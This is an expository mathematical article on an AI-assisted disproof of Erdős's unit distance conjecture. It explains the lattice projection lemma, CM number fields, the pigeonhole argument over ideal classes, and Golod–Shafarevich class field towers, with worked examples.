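The proof for typical norms shows why the circle differs. Suppose n points in the plane have more than n log₂ n unit distances, and list the unit vectors that join them. If the vectors were independent, meaning none was a combination of the others with rational coefficients, they could account for at most ½·n log₂ n pairs, the number in the arrangement of sums described earlier. Now suppose the rational combinations of any ℓ vectors from the list never include more than 2ℓ vectors of the list. Then some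 independent subset would account for more than ½·n log₂ n pairs, which is impossible. So, for some ℓ, the list must contain ℓ vectors whose rational combinations include more than 2ℓ of its members.

For most norms no such coincidences exist, because a slight change in the shape of the unit circle destroys them. The ordinary circle has many, since rational combinations of the vectors 1 and i alone include infinitely many unit vectors, among them all those in Erdős's grid. The theorems on typical norms show that an arrangement needs such coincidences to have far more than n log n unit distances, but they don't limit how many unit distances the coincidences can produce for the ordinary circle.

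## Turning a high-dimensional lattice into points in the plane

The arrangement of all sums of d unit vectors, described earlier, is a d-dimensional cube flattened into the plane so that every edge has length 1. It gives fewer unit distances than the square grid because each corner of the cube has only d edges.

The model's proof also projects a high-dimensional arrangement to the plane, but it uses a lattice, a regular grid of points closed under addition and subtraction, instead of a cube. In the right lattice, the number of vectors that project to unit vectors grows exponentially with the dimension.

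### The window and the projection

The lattice lies in C^f, the space of lists (z₁, …, z_f) of f complex numbers. Each complex number is a point in a plane, so C^f has 2f ordinary dimensions. We call a lattice vector special if all f of its coordinates have absolute value 1.

The proof projects each point from C^f to the plane by keeping only its first coordinate. If two lattice points differ by a special vector, their first coordinates differ by a complex number of absolute value 1, so their projections are at distance 1.

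A lattice has infinitely many points, but the construction needs finitely many, so it uses only the lattice points in a window B_R. This window is a product of f discs of radius R, consisting of all points of C^f whose coordinates have absolute value at most R. Any two lattice points in the window that differ by a special vector produce a unit distance.

The projection keeps only one coordinate, but special vectors must have absolute value 1 in every coordinate to limit how far they can move a point relative to the window. A vector with first coordinate 1 and second coordinate 1,000 would also project to a unit vector, but adding it to a point in a window of moderate size would give a point outside the window. Adding a special vector moves every coordinate by exactly 1, so it always takes a point of the smaller window B_(R−1) to a point of B_R.

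### The lemma and its parameters

Alon and colleagues state this as Lemma 2.1 of their paper, with five parameters. One is a separation length, which they call δ. We call it s here because δ already denotes the gain in the exponent in OpenAI's theorem. The lemma's number u is unrelated to the function u(n).

- f is the number of complex coordinates.
- s is the separation length, with 0 < s ≤ 1. Any two different lattice points differ by at least s in at least one coordinate.
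- u measures the supply of special vectors, of which there are at least u^f.
- v measures how sparse the lattice is for its separation length. The covolume of a lattice is the volume of space per lattice point, and v has to be large enough that the covolume is at most (vs²)^f.
- R is the radius of the window. It can be any number from 2 upwards.

The lemma also assumes that the lattice spans C^f and that no two lattice points have the same projection. Then for every R ≥ 2 there is a way to shift the lattice so that its points in B_R project to a planar set with

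number of points ≤ (9R²/s²)^f and

2 × number of unit distances ≥ (πuR²/(4vs²))^f.

The 2 appears because the proof counts each pair in both directions.

### Proof of the lower bound on pairs

The number of lattice points in a window depends on where the lattice sits. For example, if the lattice is a line of points spaced 1 apart, an interval of length 2.5 contains two or three of them, depending on the shift, and the average over all shifts is 2.5. Some shift must give at least the average, and since the count is a whole number, that shift gives three.

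The same argument works in C^f. If the shift is random, the average number of lattice points in a region is the region's volume divided by the covolume. The window B_(R−1) has volume (π(R−1)²)^f, because it is a product of f discs. So for some shift it contains at least

(π(R−1)²)^f / covolume

points. From each of them, at least u^f special vectors lead to points in B_R. (Shifting the lattice doesn't change the differences between its points, so the special vectors remain available.) Multiplying gives the number of ordered pairs. Since R is at least 2, R − 1 is at least R/2, and the covolume is at most (vs²)^f. The number of ordered pairs is therefore at least

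u^f × (πR²/4)^f / (vs²)^f = (πuR²/(4vs²))^f.

Each ordered pair projects to a unit distance, and different pairs stay different because no two points have the same projection.

### Proof of the upper bound on points

Each point in the window is the centre of a small copy of the window with radius s/2. These copies can overlap only at their edges, because any two centres are at least s apart in some coordinate. All the copies fit into the window of radius R + s/2. Since s is at most 1 and R is at least 2, they also fit into the window of radius 3R/2.

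The number of points is then at most the volume of that larger window divided by the volume of one small copy. In each coordinate the ratio of areas is

(3R/2)² / (s/2)² = 9R²/s²,

and raising this to the power f gives the bound. It holds for every shift, so it holds for the one that the averaging argument picks out.

### Why the exponent stays above 1

Dividing the bound on ordered pairs by the bound on points gives (πu/(36v))^f. Both R and s cancel. This quotient grows exponentially with f when

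u > 36v/π, or about 11.46v.

To see what this means for the exponent, write X = πuR²/(4vs²) and Y = 9R²/s², so that there are at least X^f ordered pairs and at most Y^f points. The condition on u makes X larger than Y, and Y is larger than 1. Taking logarithms,

log(ordered pairs) / log(points) ≥ (f log X)/(f log Y) = 1 + log(πu/(36v)) / log(9R²/s²).

The exponent does not depend on f, so if lattices with the same u, v and s exist in higher and higher dimensions, they all give the same exponent, which is greater than 1. Counting unordered pairs instead subtracts log 2 from the numerator, which grows in proportion to f, so the effect disappears in the limit. Since n points have fewer than n² ordered pairs, n is more than X^(f/2) and tends to infinity, as the theorem requires.

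Erdős's grid shows why f has to grow. Take the Gaussian integers divided by 5, a lattice in C^1. Its s is 1/5, its covolume is 1/25 and its v is 1. The 12 special vectors give u = 12, which just satisfies the condition. With R = 2, the lemma gives at least 942 ordered pairs, or 471 unit distances, among at most 900 points. A row of 900 points spaced one unit apart already has 899 unit distances. Enlarging the window doesn't help much, because each point of this lattice has at most 12 neighbours at unit distance, so there are never more than six unit distances per point.

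In higher dimensions, the number of unit distances per point is at least ½(πu/(36v))^f. If u is exactly twice the threshold, this bound is ½·2^f. If also s = 1/100 and R = 2, there are at most 360,000^f points, so the gain in the exponent is log 2/log 360,000, or about 0.054. With s equal to one millionth, it would be about 0.022. A small separation length s reduces the gain but can't remove it. Alon and colleagues stress this because 1/s is very large compared with u in their construction.

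### The original count

The constant 36/π comes from two loose bounds in this proof, which uses volume to bound the number of pairs from below and packing to bound the number of points from above. OpenAI's paper avoids most of the resulting loss by comparing pairs and points in the same shifted window.

Fix a special vector w. Both x and x + w lie in the window when x lies in the overlap of the window with a copy of itself moved by −w. In each coordinate this is the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are 1 apart. Let ρ be the share of a disc's area that lies in the overlap. It is about 0.685 for R = 2 and 0.936 for R = 10, and it tends to 1 as R grows. Averaging over all shifts gives

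average number of ordered pairs = number of special vectors × ρ^f × average number of points.

So for some shift, the number of ordered pairs is at least (uρ)^f times the number of points. The covolume appears in both averages and cancels, so v is unnecessary. Any fixed u greater than 1 is enough, because a large R brings ρ close enough to 1 to keep uρ above 1. The packing argument still bounds the number of points, by (4R/s)^(2f) in OpenAI's version.

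The companion paper's condition is therefore stricter than the geometry requires. This doesn't matter for disproving the conjecture, because the paper's construction can make u arbitrarily large for a given v. To get a good exponent, Sawin went back to comparing both counts in the same shift.

### Number fields

A typical lattice has no special vectors at all. The proof gets suitable ones from number fields.

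A number field consists of the rational numbers together with a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients, and everything that addition, subtraction, multiplication and division produce from them. Its degree is its dimension over the rationals, meaning the number of rational coordinates that describe an element. The field Q(i), whose elements are a + bi with a and b rational, has degree 2. The field Q(√2, i) has degree 4, since its elements are

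a + b√2 + ci + d√2·i

with a, b, c and d rational. One root is enough to generate it: ζ = (1 + i)/√2 satisfies ζ⁴ + 1 = 0, its square is i, and ζ + 1/ζ is √2.

An embedding places the field inside the complex numbers and preserves sums and products. The numbers √2 and −√2 satisfy the same equation, x² = 2, so replacing one with the other throughout gives another embedding. The same is true of i and −i. These two choices give Q(√2, i) four embeddings, and in general the number of embeddings equals the degree of the field.

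Exchanging i and −i only reflects the picture in the horizontal axis, so it is enough to use one embedding from each mirror-image pair. For Q(√2, i) that leaves two, and each element gives a point of C²:

(a + b√2 + ci + d√2·i, a − b√2 + ci − d√2·i).

In the fields that the proof uses, every embedding has a different mirror image. A field of degree 2f then gives points of C^f.

The field's integers form the lattice. These are all the elements that are roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1, and together they are called the ring of integers. In the rationals they are the ordinary whole numbers, and in Q(i) they are the Gaussian integers. In Q(√2, i) they are the elements for which a and c are whole numbers, and b and d are either both whole numbers or both halves of odd numbers. The number ζ is of the latter kind, with b = d = ½.

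These points are well separated in C². Multiplying the values of a nonzero integer of the field under all four embeddings gives a nonzero whole number, called its norm. Mirror images have the same absolute value, so

|z₁|² × |z₂|² ≥ 1,

and at least one of the two coordinates has absolute value 1 or more. The difference of two integers of the field is another one, so the separation length is s = 1. The same argument works in any degree.

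### Why the projection needs a window

No two elements of the field have the same first coordinate, so the projection is injective, as the lemma requires. If two elements did share a first coordinate, their difference would be a nonzero element x whose first coordinate is 0. An embedding preserves products, so the first coordinate of x times 1/x would also be 0. But x times 1/x is 1, and the first coordinate of 1 is 1.

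The projected points are nevertheless dense in the plane, meaning that every disc, however small, contains some of them. Consider the powers of √2 − 1, which is about 0.414. The tenth power is

(√2 − 1)^10 = 3363 − 2378√2 ≈ 0.00015.

This is an integer of the field, and so are its products with Gaussian integers. Their projections form a square grid with spacing 0.00015. Higher powers give finer grids, so the projected points come as close as we like to any point of the plane. Alon and colleagues note that the projected points are not discrete whenever the degree is 3 or more.

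So we can't choose a finite set by drawing a disc or a square in the plane, as Erdős did with his grid, because either shape would contain infinitely many projected points. In C², however, the points are still far apart. The second coordinate of the tiny number above is 3363 + 2378√2, about 6,726, so a window with R = 2 excludes it.

That window, centred at 0, contains 57 integers of Q(√2, i). To find the unit distances among their projections, we can write any integer of the field as A + Bζ, where A and B are Gaussian integers. Its first coordinate has squared absolute value N + t√2 and its second has N − t√2, where N = |A|² + |B|² and t is a whole number. Because √2 is irrational, the first value is 1 only if N = 1 and t = 0, which makes the second value 1 too. So every unit distance comes from a special vector. Since N = 1, there are only eight of these, the powers of ζ, and they project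 to the corners of a regular octagon.

Counting the pairs that differ by one of these eight vectors gives 112 unit distances among the 57 points. A 7 × 8 square grid does better with 56 points, since it has 142 unit distances when scaled so that a distance of √5 becomes the unit. Understanding AI illustrates a larger arrangement built in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, which is also fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

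With eight special vectors in two coordinates, u = √8, or about 2.8. Allowing denominators gives more special vectors. For example, (3 + 4i)/5 has absolute value 1 under every embedding of Q(√2, i), although it isn't an integer of the field. The proof therefore divides the ring of integers by a fixed whole number D, which makes the lattice finer and reduces s to 1/D. Finding many special vectors with the same D is the arithmetic half of the argument.

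### The discriminant and the root discriminant

The remaining parameter is v, which depends on the field's discriminant. A basis of the ring of integers is a set of elements such that every integer of the field is a whole-number combination of them in exactly one way. The values of these elements under each embedding form a square table, and the discriminant is the square of the table's determinant. For the Gaussian integers, with basis 1 and i, the rows are (1, i) and (1, −i), so the determinant is −2i and the discriminant is −4. For Q(√2, i), the discriminant is 256.

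*The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) gives the covolume as the square root of the discriminant when all embeddings are real. In C^f, each complex coordinate contributes an extra factor of ½, so the covolume is 2^(−f) times the square root of the discriminant's absolute value. This gives 1 for the Gaussian integers and 16/4 = 4 for Q(√2, i).

Discriminants of fields with different degrees are hard to compare. The root discriminant adjusts for degree by raising the absolute value of the discriminant to the power 1/degree. This gives √4 = 2 for Q(i) and the fourth root of 256, or 4, for Q(√2, i). If a field has degree 2f and root discriminant r, its ring of integers has covolume (r/2)^f.

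Dividing the ring by D divides the covolume by D^(2f), since C^f has 2f real dimensions. The covolume becomes (r/(2D²))^f. With s = 1/D this equals (rs²/2)^f, so we can take

v = r/2.

The denominator D cancels, so the lemma's condition u > 36v/π becomes u > 18r/π ≈ 5.73r, where r is the root discriminant. In a field of degree 2f, there must therefore be more than (18r/π)^f special vectors. For Q(√2, i), that is at least 526.

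If r grew with the degree, u would have to grow too. This happens if we build larger fields in the obvious way, by adjoining more square roots. Adjoining √3 to Q(√2, i) raises the root discriminant from 4 to about 6.9, and adjoining √5 as well raises it to about 15.5. To keep u, v and s fixed, the proof needs fields of ever higher degree whose root discriminants stay below a fixed bound. These fields come from class field towers.

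## Finding many numbers of absolute value one

The lattice construction needs many elements of a number field that have absolute value 1 under every embedding and share a fixed denominator D. Some such elements come from factoring primes in the Gaussian integers, as (3 + 4i)/5 came from 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). In many other fields, the factors this method needs don't exist as numbers, so number theorists use ideals instead.

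### Prime ideals and splitting

The field Q(√−23) is a small example. Its integers are the numbers (a + b√−23)/2, where a and b are whole numbers that are both even or both odd. Let ω = (1 + √−23)/2 and let ω̄ be its conjugate. Then ωω̄ = (1 + 23)/4 = 6, so 6 has two factorisations:

6 = 2 · 3 = ω · ω̄.

None of these four factors can be factored further. An integer of the field has squared absolute value (a² + 23b²)/4, where a and b are ordinary integers. A proper factor of 2, 3, ω or ω̄ would need a squared absolute value of 2 or 3, which is impossible because a² + 23b² is never 8 or 12.

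An ideal is a set of integers of the field that contains the sum of any two of its members and all multiples of each member by integers of the field. The multiples of a single number α form an ideal, which we write as (α). Ideals of this kind are called principal. Others need two generators, such as

A = all numbers 2x + ωy, and B = all numbers 3x + ωy,

where x and y are any integers of the field. The product of two ideals consists of all products of a member of one with a member of the other, and all sums of such products. So AB contains 3ω and 2ω, and therefore their difference ω. Everything in AB is a multiple of ω, because 6 is ωω̄, so AB = (ω).

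Let Ā and B̄ be the mirror images of A and B, with every member replaced by its conjugate. The same kind of calculation gives AĀ = (2) and BB̄ = (3). The two factorisations of 6 are therefore one factorisation into ideals, grouped in two ways:

(6) = (AĀ)(BB̄) = (AB)(ĀB̄).

The four ideals are prime, which means they don't factor any further. In every number field, each nonzero ideal factors into prime ideals in exactly one way, apart from order.

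A prime number splits completely in a field of degree d if it is a product of d different prime ideals, the most that the degree allows. In Q(√−23), which has degree 2, both 2 and 3 do this. In a field of higher degree, one prime number can have more factors. In Q(√2, i), the polynomial x⁴ + 1 has the roots ζ = (1 + i)/√2, ζ³, ζ⁵ and ζ⁷, so putting x = 2 gives

17 = (2 − ζ)(2 − ζ³)(2 − ζ⁵)(2 − ζ⁷).

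Since ζ⁷ is the conjugate of ζ and ζ⁵ is the conjugate of ζ³, these factors form two conjugate pairs, and there are four ways to choose one factor from each pair. In the Gaussian integers, 17 has only one pair, 4 + i and 4 − i, so there are two choices. If a prime splits completely in a field of degree 2f and its prime factors come in conjugate pairs, there are f pairs and 2^f choices.

### Ideal classes

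The construction needs numbers, so the ideals eventually have to be replaced by generators. A has no generator, because if A were (α), then αᾱ would generate AĀ = (2), and α would have squared absolute value 2, which is impossible. But the ratio of two ideals without generators can still be principal.

Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one by an element of the field gives the other. The principal ideals form one class. Multiplying ideals also multiplies their classes, so the classes form a group, called the class group. The class number h(K) is the number of classes in the field K. It is finite, and equals 1 when every ideal is principal, as in the Gaussian integers.

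The class number of Q(√−23) is 3. By a theorem of Minkowski, every class contains an ideal of norm at most (2/π)√23, or about 3.05. (The norm of an ideal is the number of possible remainders on division by it.) The only ideals this small are (1), A, Ā, B and B̄. Since AB and AĀ are both principal, B and Ā are in the same class, and so are B̄ and A. So there are at most three classes, those of (1), A and Ā.

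These three are different. If A and Ā were in the same class, A² would be in the class of AĀ = (2) and so would be principal. Its generator would have squared absolute value 4, but the only such integers of the field are 2 and −2, which generate AĀ, not A².

### CM fields

In a CM field, an element that has absolute value 1 under one embedding has it under all of them.

We build a CM (complex multiplication) field from a totally real field F, meaning a field whose embeddings are all real. We adjoin to F a square root θ of a totally negative element, meaning one that is negative under every embedding of F. For example, adjoining θ = i to the rationals gives Q(i), and adjoining it to Q(√2) gives Q(√2, i).

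Every element of the larger field K has the form x = a + bθ, with a and b in F. The map c sends x to a − bθ. Any embedding of K sends a and b to real numbers and θ to a purely imaginary number, because θ² becomes negative. So c becomes complex conjugation under every embedding.

Suppose x has absolute value 1 under one embedding. That embedding sends x·c(x) to |x|² = 1. An embedding never sends two different elements to the same number, so x·c(x) = 1 in the field itself. Applying any other embedding to this equation gives |x|² = 1 there too.

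The condition that θ² is totally negative matters. Consider the field generated by a root θ of x⁴ = 2. Here θ² is a square root of 2, which is positive under some embeddings and negative under others. The element

x = (1 + θ)/(1 − θ)

has absolute value 1 when θ is 1.189i, since the numerator and denominator are then conjugates. When θ is 1.189, however, x is about −11.57. This x is also an integer of the field, and so are its powers. The field therefore has infinitely many integers of absolute value 1 under the first embedding, without any denominator at all, but under the other embedding their sizes are 11.57, 134, 1,549 and so on, and the window excludes all but a few of them.

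Sawin gives another reason for using CM fields. The squared length x·c(x) always lies in F, which has half the degree of K and so, intuitively, fewer elements. Many elements of K can therefore have the same squared length, and dividing one by another gives an element of absolute value 1.

### The pigeonhole lemma

The lemma that produces the special vectors is Lemma 2.2 of Alon and colleagues. Take a CM field K and g pairs of conjugate prime ideals, P₁ and P̄₁ up to P_g and P̄_g, all different. Choose a positive whole number k_j for each pair. The lemma guarantees at least

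(k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)···(k_g + 1) / h(K)

elements of absolute value 1, with a common denominator that depends only on the numbers k_j and the prime numbers that the ideals divide.

The proof begins by forming products of ideals. Each product has k_j factors from the j-th pair, a_j of them equal to P_j and the rest equal to P̄_j. Each a_j can take k_j + 1 values, from 0 to k_j, so there are (k₁ + 1)···(k_g + 1) products. By unique factorisation, these are all different ideals.

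There are h(K) ideal classes, so by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least the average number of these ideals per class, which is the number in the lemma. If J is a fixed ideal in that class, then for every ideal I in the class, the ratio I/J is principal, so it equals (α) for some element α of the field.

For each of these α, the required element is

w = α/ᾱ.

Its absolute value is 1 because α and ᾱ have the same length. Two things remain to check.

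- Different ideals I give different elements w. If I contains a_j factors P_j and J contains b_j, then P_j appears in α with exponent a_j − b_j, and in ᾱ with the opposite exponent. In w its exponent is therefore 2(a_j − b_j), so w determines all the numbers a_j.
- The denominator is bounded. No exponent in w is below −2k_j. If the ideals divide a single prime number q and every k_j is equal to k, then q^(2k)·w is an integer of the field, and we can take D = q^(2k). The degree of the field doesn't enter.

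A larger field has more prime ideals above the same q, so the number of elements increases while D stays the same. The construction can therefore keep the separation length fixed as the dimension grows.

Dividing α by its conjugate is necessary because α itself may not have absolute value one. Every ideal I in the collection has the same product with its mirror image, so (αᾱ) = (1). This only makes αᾱ a unit, an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field. In Q(√2, i), for instance, 1 + √2 is a unit because (1 + √2)(√2 − 1) = 1. So α and (1 + √2)α generate the same ideal, although the absolute value of the second is about 2.41 times that of the first. Since 1 + √2 is real, it equals its own conjugate and cancels in the division.

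### The recipe with 5 and 13

In Q(i) the class number is 1, so all the ideals are in one class and the sorting loses nothing. The primes 5 and 13 each supply one pair, 2 ± i and 3 ± 2i. With both exponents k_j equal to 1 there are 2 · 2 = 4 products. Taking J to be the ideal generated by 4 − 7i gives:

| Factors chosen | Product | α = product/(4 − 7i) | w = α/ᾱ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − i, 3 − 2i | 4 − 7i | 1 | 1 |
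| 2 + i, 3 − 2i | 8 − i | (3 + 4i)/5 | (−7 + 24i)/25 |
| 2 − i, 3 + 2i | 8 + i | (5 + 12i)/13 | (−119 + 120i)/169 |
| 2 + i, 3 + 2i | 4 + 7i | (−33 + 56i)/65 | (−2047 − 3696i)/4225 |

The numbers α already have absolute value 1. Multiplying them by 1, −1, i and −i gives the 16 unit vectors that the square grid gets from m = 65. The last step of the recipe only squares the numbers α, which raises the common denominator from 65 to 65² = 4225.

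The lemma guarantees only a small share of the numbers of absolute value 1 that exist. For example, Q(i) contains 100 such numbers with denominator 4225, as one can count from the solutions of a² + b² = 4225², but the lemma guarantees four. This undercount affects the size of the final exponent but not whether it exceeds 1.

In Q(√−23) the sorting matters. The primes 2 and 3 give the four products AB, AB̄, ĀB and ĀB̄. The first and last are principal, AB̄ is in the class of Ā, and ĀB is in the class of A. Four ideals in three classes leave at least one class with two, here the principal class, and

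α = ω/ω̄ = (−11 + √−23)/12

has absolute value 1, since 11² + 23 = 12².

We can also use a single prime with a large exponent. With k = 300, the factors A and Ā of 2 give 301 ideals, and at least 101 of them must be in the same class. Increasing k produces more elements, and the loss is still only a factor of 3.

### Split primes against the class number

The argument now depends on whether the number of ideals grows faster than the number of classes. This is easy to arrange in a single field, as the last example shows, but the lattice construction requires infinitely many fields of increasing degree, whose class numbers can grow very quickly.

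Let K have degree 2f, and suppose that t prime numbers split completely in it. They supply tf conjugate pairs. With the same exponent k for every pair, there are (k + 1)^(tf) ideals. If the class number is at most H^f for some constant H, the lemma gives at least

((k + 1)^t / H)^f

elements of absolute value 1. Both the gain and the loss are exponential in f, so it is enough to compare (k + 1)^t with H.

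The root discriminant r controls H. For fields of degree at least 4, Alon and colleagues use the bound that the class number is at most the absolute value of the discriminant, which is r^(2f), so H can be r². Minkowski's theorem makes a bound of this kind plausible, because every ideal class contains an ideal whose norm is within a limit that depends on the discriminant, and only finitely many ideals have norms within that limit.

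The previous section's condition asked for more than (18r/π)^f special vectors. With H = r², this becomes

(k + 1)^t > 18r³/π.

If r were 100, the right-hand side would be about 5.7 million. Then 23 split primes with k = 1 would be enough, because 2^23 is about 8.4 million. One split prime with k around 5.73 million would also be enough. The model's proof used k = 1 and many primes, and its condition in OpenAI's paper is that t log 2 − log H is positive. Sawin suggested using a single prime after reading that proof.

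A larger root discriminant r makes the lattice sparser and also allows more ideal classes, so the class number is a second reason to keep r bounded.

When K is F(i), with F totally real, this can be restated in terms of sums of squares. For each special vector w with denominator D, we can write 2Dw as x + iy, where x and y are integers of F and x² + y² = 4D². (The 2 clears the halves that can appear in integers of F(i).) So the number of ways to write the fixed number 4D² as a sum of two squares in these fields grows exponentially with the degree. Alon and colleagues note that in any one field, the number of ways grows more slowly than every positive power of D.

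### Other ways to sort

Sawin's sharper version sorts each ideal into a pigeonhole together with a generator of its norm to F, so that two ideals in the same pigeonhole differ by an element with exactly the required squared length. This removes the need to divide by the conjugate, and so avoids the squaring that doubled the exponents in the denominator. The number of pigeonholes is at most 2^(f+1) times the relative class number h(K)/h(F), which leaves out the classes already present in F. Sawin also takes an arbitrary ideal as the lattice, whereas the original proof used the ring of integers divided by D.

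On his blog What's new, Terence Tao describes a more elementary version that hardly mentions ideals. Let m be a product of split primes. Tao finds many sublattices of the ring of integers in which ww̄ is a multiple of m for every element w. By Minkowski's theorem, each sublattice contains a short nonzero w, so the quotient ww̄/m is small. There are few small quotients and many sublattices, so many of these w must have the same ww̄. Tao regards the two approaches as largely equivalent. The possible quotients play the role of the ideal classes, and both approaches require a small discriminant.

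### Where the step comes from

Number theorists already knew the idea of comparing split primes with ideal classes well, but used it for a different purpose. In *Reflection principles and bounds for class group torsion*, Ellenberg and Venkatesh used it to bound the ℓ-torsion of a class group, the classes that become trivial when raised to a fixed power ℓ. They write that they learned the idea from Kannan Soundararajan's work, and that Philippe Michel independently suggested it in a slightly different context. They also cite earlier uses by Boyd and Kisilevsky and by Madan and Madden. *Counting problems*, a 2022 survey, traces most of the significant recent progress on class group torsion to Ellenberg and Venkatesh's lemma.

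Q(√−23) illustrates their argument. If b isn't 0, the squared absolute value (a² + 23b²)/4 is at least 23/4, so the only principal ideals of norm below 5.75 come from ordinary whole numbers. The ideals A and A² have norms 2 and 4 and don't come from whole numbers, so neither is principal. The class of A therefore isn't 2-torsion. In *Points of low height on P1 over number fields*, Ellenberg explains that, in general, there are many small ideals but no small principal ones, so the small ideals must represent different classes even after one ignores ℓ-th powers. The more such classes there are, the smaller the ℓ-torsion must be.

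Ellenberg and Venkatesh wanted the ideals to fall into different classes. Two ideals in the same class would have produced an element too small to exist. The unit distance proof takes so many ideals that some must share a class, and then uses the elements they produce. Alon and colleagues add that the earlier argument needed only one such element, and the exact size of its denominator mattered. The new proof needs exponentially many elements, but any fixed denominator works.

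The earlier bounds also contain constants that depend on the degree of the field, which becomes a problem when the degree tends to infinity instead of staying fixed. Ellenberg and Venkatesh also had to find small split primes in whatever field they were given. Proving that enough of them exist is so hard that their general theorem assumes the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In the unit distance problem we can choose the fields, so the proof builds fields in which the chosen primes split.

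## Number fields of growing degree and the completed proof

Although the problem is about the plane, the proof needs number fields of ever higher degree, because any single CM field, even one that looks better than the Gaussian integers, gives only Erdős's rate. Will Sawin shows this in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues by fixing a field K and counting unit distances in larger and larger patches of its integers.

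### Why one field isn't enough

Let F be the totally real field inside K, and let f be its degree. Let N be the number of prime ideals of F that have norm below some bound X and split in K. Choosing one factor of each gives 2^N ideals of K. The class group reduces this count by only a constant factor because the field is fixed, so roughly 2^N elements of K have the same length under every embedding.

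Let P be the product of the N norms. Each element has norm P, so a typical coordinate has absolute value about P^(1/(2f)). A window a few times larger than that, in 2f real dimensions, contains on the order of P lattice points, so n is about P.

The prime ideal theorem extends the prime number theorem to number fields. Every number field has about X/log X prime ideals of norm below X, whatever its degree, and about half of those in F split in K. Therefore

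N ≈ X/(2 log X) and log n ≈ log P ≈ X/2.

Eliminating X gives N ≈ log n/log log n, so each point has about 2^N = n^(log 2/log log n) neighbours. This matches the square grid's bound, including the constant log 2, and does not depend on the degree f.

It disappears because a prime that splits completely has more factors in a larger field, but fewer primes split completely. Compare the Gaussian integers with Q(√2, i), whose totally real subfield is Q(√2). A prime that leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 supplies two suitable ideals of Q(√2), but only a quarter of all primes are of this kind. There are 37 of them below 1,000, which makes 74 ideals. The primes 3, 5, 11, 13, 19 and 29 stay prime in Q(√2) and add one ideal each, of norm p², for a total of 80. In the Gaussian integers the corresponding count is the number of primes below 1,000 that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, which is also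 80. (The exact tie is luck, but the ratio of the two counts tends to 1.)

Sawin points out that the lower-order terms come mainly from the zeros of the field's zeta function. These zeros make the count oscillate, so a given field does slightly better for some X and slightly worse for others. The calculation gives no reason to think that the choice of field matters, let alone to try a whole sequence of fields.

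### Fixed primes and growing degree

The model kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow. In the square grid, the prime 101 doubles the number of neighbours once. In a totally real field of degree f where 101 splits completely, it has f prime factors, each of norm 101. If these all split again in K, the construction doubles the number of neighbours f times, and each doubling multiplies the number of points by only 101. With n = 101^f points, each point has 2^f neighbours, which is about n^0.15 for every f.

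This estimate leaves out losses from the class number and the sparseness of the lattice. They can't be negligible in general, since the same estimate for the prime 5 would exceed the upper bound of n^(4/3). In a fixed field the losses are constant, but here they grow with the degree. If they grow no faster than B^f for some fixed B, a large enough exponent k for the prime ideals above 101 can still outweigh them.

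Bloom (2026), in *Sum-product, unit distances, and number fields*, compares this with a trick from additive combinatorics. The set {0, 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 14} has 26 different sums of two members and 25 different differences. This small excess of sums might be an accident of small numbers, but the set of all lists of f members, added place by place, has 26^f sums and 25^f differences. The number of sums is therefore the number of differences to the power 1.012, however large f is, so a constant-factor advantage in each dimension becomes a fixed gain in the exponent. For unit distances one can't simply form lists, because the points must lie in the plane, but number fields of high degree serve the same purpose.

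The losses stay below B^f if the root discriminants of the fields stay below a fixed bound. As described earlier, they don't stay bounded when we adjoin i and more and more square roots of primes. The number of split primes then has to grow, and the primes themselves get larger. Even so, such fields beat the square grid. Levent Alpöge used them in a one-page disproof of the stronger form of the conjecture, and *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* is a computer-checked version of it. On What's new, Terence Tao gives the best bound from fields of this kind as n^(1+c/log log log n). The exponent's excess over 1 tends to 0, but extremely slowly. When n has 10^30 digits, 1/log log log n is still about 0.24. This construction therefore doesn't refute the weaker form of the conjecture, and doing so takes fields with bounded root discriminants.

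### Ramification and class field towers

A prime ramifies in a number field if some prime ideal occurs more than once in its factorisation. For example, 2 ramifies in the Gaussian integers, where (2) = (1 + i)², and 5 ramifies in Q(√5), where (5) = (√5)². A prime ramifies exactly when it divides the field's discriminant. If no prime ideal of F ramifies in an extension E, then E has the same root discriminant as F.

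The field Q(√−23) has such an extension. Adjoining the roots of x³ − x − 1 gives a field of degree 6, and both fields have root discriminant √23, about 4.80. The larger field is the Hilbert class field of Q(√−23), its largest unramified extension with a commutative symmetry group. The degree of a Hilbert class field over the original field equals the original field's class number, which is 3 here.

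Taking the Hilbert class field of each new field in turn gives a chain called a class field tower, which stops if it reaches a field with class number 1. For Q(√−23) this happens after one step. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some towers never stop. The fields in an infinite tower have unbounded degrees but the same root discriminant.

Alon and colleagues use a variant that starts from the rational numbers. Because the rationals have no unramified extensions, the variant allows a few fixed odd primes to ramify, and it uses only fields whose symmetry groups have 2-power order. In such a field, an odd prime p contributes a factor of p^(1−1/e) to the root discriminant, where e is the number of times each prime ideal above p is repeated in the factorization of p. This factor is always less than p, so if only 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 ramify, the root discriminant is below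 3·5·7·11·13·17 = 255,255, however large the field is.

The tower must not ramify at 2, because that prime's contribution to the root discriminant has no such limit. The fields generated by i, a primitive eighth root of unity, a primitive sixteenth root and so on ramify only at 2, but their root discriminants keep doubling, from 2 to 4 to 8. The proof adjoins i only once, at the end, which at most doubles the root discriminant, to no more than 510,510.

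### The Golod–Shafarevich criterion

To show that the tower is infinite, nobody has to write down its fields. It is enough to study their symmetries.

A symmetry of a field rearranges its elements but preserves sums and products. The field Q(√2, i) has four symmetries. One leaves every element fixed, one changes the sign of √2, one changes the sign of i, and one changes both signs. The symmetries of a field form its Galois group, and in all the fields considered here, the number of symmetries equals the degree. Let G be the Galois group of the field formed by combining all totally real fields of the permitted kind. If G is infinite, the permitted fields have arbitrarily large degrees.

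We can describe a group by generators and relations. Generators are members from which we can build all the others, and relations are equations between generators from which all other equations follow. The four symmetries above have two generators, a and b, and three relations: a² = 1, b² = 1 and ab = ba. Two generators with no relations produce an infinite group, so a group needs enough relations to be finite.

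The Golod–Shafarevich criterion applies to groups like G, whose finite quotients all have orders that are powers of one fixed prime. If such a group is nontrivial, needs d generators, and can be described with at most d²/4 relations, it is infinite.

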